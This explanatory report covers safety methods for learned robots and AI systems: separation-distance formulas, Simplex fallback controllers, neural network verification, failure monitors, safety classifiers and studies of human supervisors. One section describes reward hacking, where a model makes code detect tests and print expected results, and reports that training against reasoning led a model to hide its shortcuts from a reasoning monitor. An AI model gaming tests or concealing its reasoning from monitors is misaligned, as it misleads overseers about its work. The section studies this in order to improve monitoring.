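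### The separation distance

A robot that moves faster than this has to stop before it reaches anyone. ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, which is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, gives the distance it must keep:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed the standards assume, while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to stop.

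| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | extra |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | extra |
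| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | extra |

The first three terms add up to 1.1 metres. The second term has a factor of a half because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same factor. The intrusion term $C$ depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, it is $8(d-14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres adds 128 millimetres.

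Engineers can also turn the formula round to get the highest permitted speed at the current distance $S$. If the robot brakes at a rate $a$ and the system reacts in time $T$, then

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(S-C)} - aT - v_h,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed and $C$ now includes the measurement errors. The robot in the example brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. Ignoring $C$, it may move at 1 metre a second when the person is 1.1 metres away and at 0.52 when the person is 0.6 metres away. At 0.16 metres it must stand still, because the person covers that distance before the brakes engage. None of this depends on what the learned model wants the arm to do.

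### Where the guarantee ends

The calculation depends on accurate inputs. A worn brake or a heavier casting lengthens the stopping distance, and the robot then stops too late even though the software applied the formula correctly. The person's speed is also assumed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres a second because its workspace is small. At 1.6 metres a second, the required distance would be 18 centimetres longer.

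The limit also covers only hazards that engineers can express as a distance, a speed or a force. If the gripper lets go of a casting in mid-swing, the casting can fly further than the arm can reach. Enforcing a separation distance also does not prevent a cracked casting from reaching the customer.

A learned person detector causes a more serious problem, because it can fail to detect someone. Bricher and Müller tested four detectors with a camera that also measures depth. The longest time each took to slow the robot ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, in which a person walks 0.5 to 1.3 metres. The detectors also misjudged positions, with depth errors of about 15 centimetres for the most accurate and more than twice that for the least accurate. Engineers can handle both faults by keeping the robot further away. But one detector missed the person entirely in some poses, and extra distance doesn't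 correct for that, because the system has no person to measure the distance to.

Replacing a gate switch with a learned detector makes the safety claim depend on an error rate as well as a fixed limit, with all the usual difficulties of estimating one. By the rule of three, showing that the detector misses fewer than one approaching person in a million takes three million representative approaches without a miss. Bricher and Müller had one test subject and state that their system is neither certified nor ready for use.

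The factory can avoid relying on the detector by keeping a laser scanner that stops the arm for anything in the scanner's field, person or not. The learned camera system can then add restrictions on the arm's movement but can't remove any. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a more ambitious design in which a learned perception system and a simpler safety system work together. It argues for using different methods or sensors because copies of the same system can share the same fault.

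### Switching to a verified backup

A robot that drives around a warehouse can't stop every time its learned controller does something odd. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives it a second controller to fall back on. Engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft and spacecraft. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, the design has three parts:

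- a high-performance controller, which can be a learned model that nobody has verified;
- a high-assurance controller, which may be slower or clumsier but which engineers can prove safe;
- a decision module, which switches to the second controller when the first one's actions may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

The decision module must switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 2 metres a second, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared, and the module checks its position every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check, the learned controller could speed the cart up to 2.2 metres a second and cover 0.21 metres. Braking from that speed takes another 1.21 metres. The module must therefore take over when the wall is 1.42 metres away, which works whatever the learned controller does within its acceleration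 limits.

On a wet floor, the brakes might be only half as effective. The cart would then need 2.63 metres to stop, and if the module waited until the wall was 1.42 metres away, the cart would hit it at almost 1.6 metres a second. Engineers could use the wet-floor switching distance all year, but the module would then take over from the learned controller unnecessarily on dry days.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out during operation which states are safe in the current context and chooses among several backup controllers. The system kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate another controller. It must recognise the context correctly, which reintroduces some dependence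 on sensors.

Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex as a complement to pre-release testing and verification, particularly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

### When stopping is dangerous

These designs need a safe state to fall back on. Since a two-legged robot falls over without power, its safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap".

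One work cell built for a Unitree G1 humanoid measures 3 by 1.5 metres and has a light curtain across its open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety computer sends the robot a radio command to halt and keep its balance. Established methods can rate the curtain and the safety computer, but not the robot's own part of the stop, because nobody has established a failure rate for its balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer.

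The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the message. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, though it would be nearer 1.3 if the radio message took the full 192 milliseconds the system allows. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

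An abrupt halt can knock a walking robot off balance, so a faster stop isn't always safer. A robot caught in mid-step also has to put its foot down before it can stand still, so the time it needs to stop depends on where it is in its stride. Engineers therefore have to plan for the slowest stop.

Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communications 12 times, in four ways, and each time it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes in 12 trials are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%. Full measurements of stopping distance are still to come. A learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely might reduce the risk, but it would give a probability instead of a guaranteed limit. ISO now lists its safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots as a committee draft.

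### Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can also prove some things about the learned model itself. In formal verification, they specify a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. A program called a verifier then either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input for which it fails, or runs out of time. The set can contain infinitely many inputs, of which testing could check only some.

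A tiny network shows how this works. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network that computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

for any $x$ between 0 and 2, and suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0, so $y$ is at most 2, which isn't enough. The verifier therefore splits the problem at $x=1$. Below 1, the second unit outputs zero and $y=x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, both units are active and $y=x-(x-1)=1$. The property therefore holds everywhere. The best current tools combine bounds and splits in this way, but each split can double the number of cases.

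An annual competition tracks what these tools can do. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The results for the following year are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which covers 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. These are some of the properties:

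| Property to prove | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|
| A controller keeps a simulated drone stable within a stated region | 275 |
| A safety certificate for a control task holds in every state within stated bounds | 1,000–4,000 |
| An aircraft collision-avoidance network gives suitable advice in stated situations | 13,000 |
| An image classifier gives the same answer after any small change to the pixels | 2.5–3.8 million |
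| A large image classifier gives the same answer after small changes to one or more pixels | 138 million |

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108. These rates may not carry over to what a company would want to verify, because the organisers and entrants chose the problems and sometimes shrank the networks to make them manageable. For instance, two of the image classifiers are cut-down vision transformers that have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of pictures correctly.

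The size of the network also matters less than the range of inputs a proof covers. The drone and control problems cover whole regions of possible states, but their networks are small, with at most six inputs. The proofs for image classifiers mostly cover small changes to a single picture. In one set of problems, the property to be proved is that a robot's camera model gives the same answer if the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

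In the casting cell, a verifier might prove that the model still rejects a certain picture of a cracked part if every pixel gets brighter or darker by one step out of 255. The proof does not cover pictures of the next cracked part, and a new lamp could change the brightness by far more. Engineers would like to verify the model for all pictures of cracked castings, but they have no mathematical description of that set. One set of problems comes closer to real changes: it uses a second network to generate distorted pictures of handwritten digits. Its proofs cover only the distortions that network can produce.

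Even these narrow properties are hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained specifically to be verifiable was right on 83.5% of its test pictures. The verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the pictures that the answer stayed right when every pixel changed by up to two steps. For the rest, it either found a counterexample or failed to finish.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold in deployment. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

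### What conservative limits cost

Robot makers and their customers object that these limits make robots too slow. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German companies that install robots, 75% of which said that safety standards limit performance. This is the opinion of companies that would benefit from looser rules, but experiments also suggest that the standards limit performance.

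Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm working near a person for a little over four hours. The arm completed 41 laps of its task with a standard filter, which assumes the person keeps approaching at constant speed, and 789 with a controller that predicted the person's movement from their acceleration. However, with that controller it missed about 7% of the points it was supposed to reach.

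The faster controller gained its speed by replacing a worst-case assumption with a prediction, which can be wrong. Parma and colleagues write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but in their test on a real arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved too suddenly for the arm to reverse in time. They suggest a larger safety margin, which would reduce the speed gain.

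Bricher and Müller found a smaller gain on a real robot. The screw-tightening task took 35.1 seconds when the arm always moved slowly, 27.0 with a laser scanner and 22.8 with the best learned detector. Most of the saving therefore came from the scanner, which is established safety equipment, and the other four seconds or so came from a detector that nobody has certified.

Companies can also recover some output without loosening the rules. A larger protective field around a robot lets it move faster, but people walking past trigger the stop more often. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked around two working cells over several shifts, then calculated how often each permitted field size would have stopped the robot. In one cell, they reduced the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Output rose by an average of 9% across the two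 cells, but there was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

The camera used by Bajrami and colleagues was not part of the safety system, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal, so an error in the camera's data could reduce output but would not disable the scanner. Even so, they couldn't recruit any companies beyond the first two, because changing an approved safety design means repeating the risk assessment, and companies were reluctant to do that for a 9% gain. They suggest choosing the best field before the cell opens, but acknowledge that the data on where people walk aren't available until the cell is running.

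## Tests of automatic monitors for robots and language models

A robot arm can obey every runtime limit and still miss its grip or stall halfway through a task, so researchers have built monitors for learned robot policies, the models that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. In published tests, the best of these monitors catch most failures, but on several tasks a simple time limit would have worked as well. In a large simulation study, the losses from acting on the alarms usually outweighed the benefits. Monitors for language models have a further weakness because training can remove the evidence they rely on.

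### A score and a threshold

At each moment, a robot monitor calculates a score for how badly the run seems to be going. The score can be based on how unfamiliar the camera images are or how uncertain the policy is about its planned movements. It can also use the policy's internal signals, which are the numbers its network computes while turning images into movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a simple formula that estimates from these signals how much of the task remains. Their score rises when the robot falls behind the pace of a typical successful run. Its AUROC was 79% in simulation and 78% on six real tasks.

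Many developers set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose the invented factory gives its arm a learned policy and records 99 successful runs. It takes the highest score from each run and sorts these peak scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of 5%, it sets the threshold at the 95th score in that order.

If the next successful run resembles the 99 recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places: below all the recorded peaks, between any two neighbours, or above them all. Five of those places are above the 95th peak, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the factory might have recorded. For the set it has, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

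Fewer runs give a weaker guarantee. The real-robot tests of Sentinel and FIPER, described below, used ten successful runs for calibration. That is too few to support a 5% target, because even with the threshold set at the highest of the ten peaks, the next run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it.

The guarantee also does not cover missed failures. Even if the score were a random number, the calibration would work just as well, but the monitor would catch only 5% of the failures. A guarantee about misses would require calibration on failed runs, but producing those can damage the robot, and no one can stage every way a robot can fail.

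### Sentinel and FIPER

The Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which runs two monitors side by side. One checks for erratic behaviour. The policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If it keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the robot may well hit it. The monitor samples many possible plans each time the policy plans, measures how much the overlapping parts of the old and new samples differ, and adds up the differences over the run.

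The other monitor uses a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts pictures, to judge from video of the run whether the robot is making progress. This can catch a robot that moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. However, it is slow. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the models Agia used, took 14 seconds on average to answer.

In a simulation where two robots close a box, the consistency monitor caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. Adding GPT-4o's verdicts raised the detection rate to 100% and the false alarm rate to 13%. The verdicts helped more on simulated tasks where most failures involved no erratic behavior. On those tasks, the consistency monitor alone caught 44% of the failures, and the two together caught 93%.

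Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair into place, with ten failed runs and ten successful ones. Sentinel caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that Sentinel misses a quarter of all failures. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

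Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, wanted earlier warnings. Their monitor, FIPER, combines two scores:

- *Unfamiliar pictures.* The developers take a network with random, fixed settings and train a second network to imitate its output on pictures from successful runs. The imitation is good on familiar pictures and poor on strange ones, so the size of its error measures how strange a picture is.
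- *Undecided plans.* The monitor samples many plans and measures how scattered they are. A few tight clusters are fine, since the robot may have several good ways to do the task. A wide spread suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, each summed over a recent time window, exceed their thresholds. An unusual image alone does not trigger an alarm, because the policy may still handle it well.

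Averaged over three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of the failures, typically 30% of the way through the time allowed, and raised false alarms in 35% of the successful runs. These figures come from a type of threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With the two types it does cover, false alarms fell to 13% and 16%, but FIPER caught only 59% and 72% of the failures, nearly halfway through the time allowed. Both false alarm rates were still above the 1% to 10% the researchers were aiming for, probably because they tested under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size, that they hadn't included in the calibration.

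### How well a stopwatch does

A robot run normally ends when the task succeeds, while a failed run often continues until time is up. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that the length of a run therefore indicates its outcome. They built a "clock" that has no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than successful runs usually do. They compared it with FIPER on the same five tasks using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing gives 50%.

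| Task | Setting | FIPER's balanced accuracy | Clock's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Simulation | 66% | 73% |
| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 73% | 50% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | Simulation | 71% | 97% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | Real robot | 85% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair | Real robot | 97% | 100% |

To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new runs with another policy and changed only the rule for when a run ends. This change raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

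A timeout is a good safeguard that every factory should have, but it doesn't require a learned monitor, and it warns late. When Li and colleagues used a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, the timeout never did significantly better than FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks. They also looked at only the runs still in progress a quarter of the way through, where a timeout is useless by construction. On those runs, FIPER did better than chance on the two block tasks but not on the task with the T-shaped object.

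In another test, with 1,248 runs, Li and colleagues measured how much the camera images add to data on the robot's position and movements. The images raised the AUROC by 0.35 percentage points, less than the two-point gain they had decided beforehand would be useful.

A monitor can also trade accuracy for an earlier alarm. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, predict what the scene will look like after the robot's next planned movements and score that prediction along with the current picture. On one simulated benchmark, their monitor had a balanced accuracy of 77%, against 81% for FIPER. But its alarms came a third of the way through failed runs on average, and FIPER's came four fifths of the way through, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the very end. A factory that can rescue a casting in mid-task would probably prefer the less accurate monitor. (It would also have to supply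 failed runs for training, which FIPER doesn't need.)

### Clutter, new lamps and reworded instructions

Conformal calibration relies on the next run resembling earlier ones, and some monitors get much worse than others when it doesn't. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors in simulation on tasks missing from the training data. The AUROC of one that measures unfamiliarity fell from 90% to 63%. The AUROC of SAFE, which is trained on both successful and failed runs to interpret the policy's internal signals, fell only from 93% to 90%.

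Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to make SAFE more robust by deliberately disturbing the robot. They added stray objects to the scene, reworded the instructions and let the policy try again, then used these extra runs to train and calibrate the monitor. They tested it under further changes, including clutter, new objects and different lighting on the real robot.

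They report F1, which combines the share $R$ of failures caught with the share $P$ of alarms that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table gives the average over nine threshold settings for the robot policies π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. The last column shows the score a monitor would get by raising an alarm in every run.

| Policy | Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
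| π0 | Simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA | Simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0 | Real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | Real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE every time, but with the real π0 robot, an alarm that was always on would have had a higher F1 score than either. It would catch every failure, and because about 58% of those runs failed, 58% of its alarms would be correct, for an F1 of 0.73. But it would also stop every successful run, and F1 doesn't count the successful runs in which a monitor correctly stays silent. SAFECAST's lower score therefore doesn't make it worthless, but it does mean that SAFECAST missed many failures, probably around half on average.

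Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs don't restore the conformal guarantee. In simulation, the monitor generally did worse when they pooled many more kinds of disturbance than when they used only stray objects and reworded instructions.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a small real-robot experiment that shows how uneven a monitor's coverage can be. On a task with two cups, a monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm. It caught all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those four attempts ended before the robot reached any situation the monitor had learned. On a task with a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful runs. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt, which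 leaves little time to intervene.

### Whether acting on an alarm helps

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. They used only simulation, because a simulator can return to an earlier moment and try something different. They saved the complete state every eight or ten steps of 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed. They then restarted the robot from these saved states 128,340 times, either letting it carry on or making it pause, open its gripper if necessary, back away and continue.

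A saved state counted as recoverable if the robot would succeed from there at least half the time. In the main test with a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of these contained a recoverable state if the robot carried on, and 34 did if it could also use the scripted recovery; the other 32 had none. With the scripted recovery, the last recoverable state typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that counted how long the arm had gone without moving much raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

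An alarm that comes too late to rescue the attempt can still save time if the robot gives up and starts again. But every false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Acting on the alarms pays only if the false alarm rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{d\,s}{w},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures that set off an alarm, $s$ the saving from stopping a failed run early, and $w$ the cost of a false alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset.

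In the OpenVLA-OFT test, about 14 runs in 100 failed, and the movement monitor raised an alarm in 12 of them. Stopping those 12 early saved 87 steps each, equivalent to 0.09 resets per run, or about 1.1 resets altogether. Each false alarm used up the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, counting the reset and the new attempt less the time saved. Less than one false alarm among the 86 successful runs, a rate of 1.0%, would therefore cancel the savings. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. The researchers had chosen the threshold for a 5% rate, so even a monitor that met its target exactly would have used up more than it saved.

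A detector that recognised every failure at the first step could tolerate a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. No real monitor showed a clear benefit on either main test set over ignoring failures until time ran out. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, the thresholds for five of eight combinations of monitor and response were so high that no alarm sounded. By contrast, the usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons.

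The result depends on failures being rare and harmless. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, stopping on an alarm from one of the monitors saved a little money. The assumed cost of a reset matters less, since the movement monitor still lost money when a reset cost only as much as two successful runs. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and none broke anything. In a real cell, there is much more reason to stop an arm that is about to crush a casting against the camera, and including the cost of a new camera in the formula gives a higher $f^*$.

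Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found that how the robot responds to an alarm matters as much as the monitor. When the robot used the scripted recovery instead of a full reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit.

### Classifiers and graders for language models

Companies that offer chatbots monitor them with similar tools. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, covers safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. Companies do much of this sort of work with classifiers, smaller models that score how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system can block the exchange or send it to a human reviewer.

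Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low false alarm rate can leave reviewers reading mostly harmless conversations. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises about 5,100 alarms, of which 95 are real, so reviewers read about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

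To find the harmful conversations the classifier missed, reviewers have to search those that raised no alarm, and at this rate a random sample would need about a million conversations to contain 100 harmful ones. Testers can also send their own harmful requests, which measures how the classifier handles the tricks they know. An engineer can test the cell in the same way with cracked castings, but a person can reword a blocked request and try again, while a cracked casting can't adapt to the inspection.

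Companies also use one language model to grade another's answers, which is cheaper than paying people to read them. They test the grader by comparing its grades with those human judges give the same answers. The overall rate of agreement can mislead when bad answers are rare, as overall accuracy can with castings, so the company needs to know both the share of bad answers the grader rejects and the share of good answers it accepts. It should also know how often two human judges agree, since a grader can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

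Robot tests measure a grader's accuracy unusually cleanly because whether the task succeeded isn't a matter of taste. In Agia's simulation of closing a box, GPT-4o rejected every run, even the successful ones, when it saw only a single picture. With video, it caught 77% of the failures and accepted 91% of the successes. On the real chair task, it caught nine of ten failures and accepted all ten successes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a small detector trained on the robot's internal signals was 13 percentage points more accurate than a vision-language model and over 2,000 times faster. The same grader can therefore be excellent or useless depending on what the developer shows it, and its score on one task doesn't carry over to the next. A company still needs some human labels to correct the grader's average.

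### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. This can reveal cheating, because a model that cheats on a task sometimes writes that it is about to. For example, a model asked for code that passes a set of tests might write that the code could detect the tests and print the expected results, and then produce that code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the work.

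A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch only the shortcuts that appear there, and training can change how many do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

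If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement even though the number of shortcuts increased. Even a flawless reader of the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

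Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

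Reasoning can be incomplete even when the penalty isn't applied to it, since the model left out about one shortcut in nine even at the start. Some models also have unusual control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

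A company that relies on such a monitor therefore needs another way to find shortcuts that the model takes without mentioning them in its reasoning. Google found them by examining the solutions. The company can give the model tasks with known shortcuts, check the finished work for signs that the model took one, and count how often the model mentions it in its reasoning. It has to repeat the count after any further training.

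## Experiments with people who supervise machines

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it well, and many systems rely on a person to catch errors that set off no alarm. The supervisor has to notice the error, have time to act, make a better decision than the machine and be free to overrule it. In experiments, people often fail to meet these conditions, though some changes to the job help.

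A supervisor can also make things worse by overruling correct answers. Suppose a model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the supervisor corrects a share $c$ of its errors but spoils a share $o$ of its right answers. The total number of errors falls only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o.$$

If the casting camera is wrong about 5 parts in 100 and the operator corrects half of those errors, the factory gains 2.5 correct verdicts. But if the operator also overturns 3% of the camera's 95 correct verdicts, the factory loses 2.85, which more than cancels the gain. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of supervisors must measure both how many errors they catch and how often they leave correct output alone.

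### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine, which overseers are meant to be aware of under the AI Act. It leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag.

In a well-known 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the picture looks, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column below applies the radiologists' accuracy to a set with that share of wrong suggestions.

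| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall, with 30% of suggestions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced radiologists scored higher than the machine, by about one point. Radiologists often disagree about these ratings, so some of the "spoiled" answers may be differences of opinion. A real product would presumably be wrong less than 30% of the time.

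Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune.

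Advice from language models has similar effects. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles whose intuitive answer tends to be wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give right or wrong answers. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they had just made a mistake.

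Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version of the ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Some studies found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right, so they aren't comparable with the 79.8% above. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised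 trial in real clinics. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

Supervisors are sometimes no better at the task than the machine they supervise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Such physicians may still catch particular errors, but if they overrule the model whenever they disagree with it, they will usually replace a better answer with a worse one.

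### Taking back control

Most research on how quickly people can take over from a machine concerns cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One collection of 520 results they cite averages 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 76 metres. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

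Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a warning time based on the average would leave many people without enough time. Even drivers who start steering quickly may do so clumsily and not yet have safe control. But Liang and colleagues also found that very early warnings can backfire, since drivers may take them for false alarms. They suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need in the specific situation and add a margin.

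Some cars give far less warning than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. The cars signaled the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane. A factory operator has an easier task, because pressing a stop button is simpler than steering, but the operator still has to recognize that the robot needs to be stopped.

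Long quiet periods make supervision harder. When people watch for rare events, their performance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off, according to *Underload on the Road*. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that this decline results from artificial laboratory tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions.

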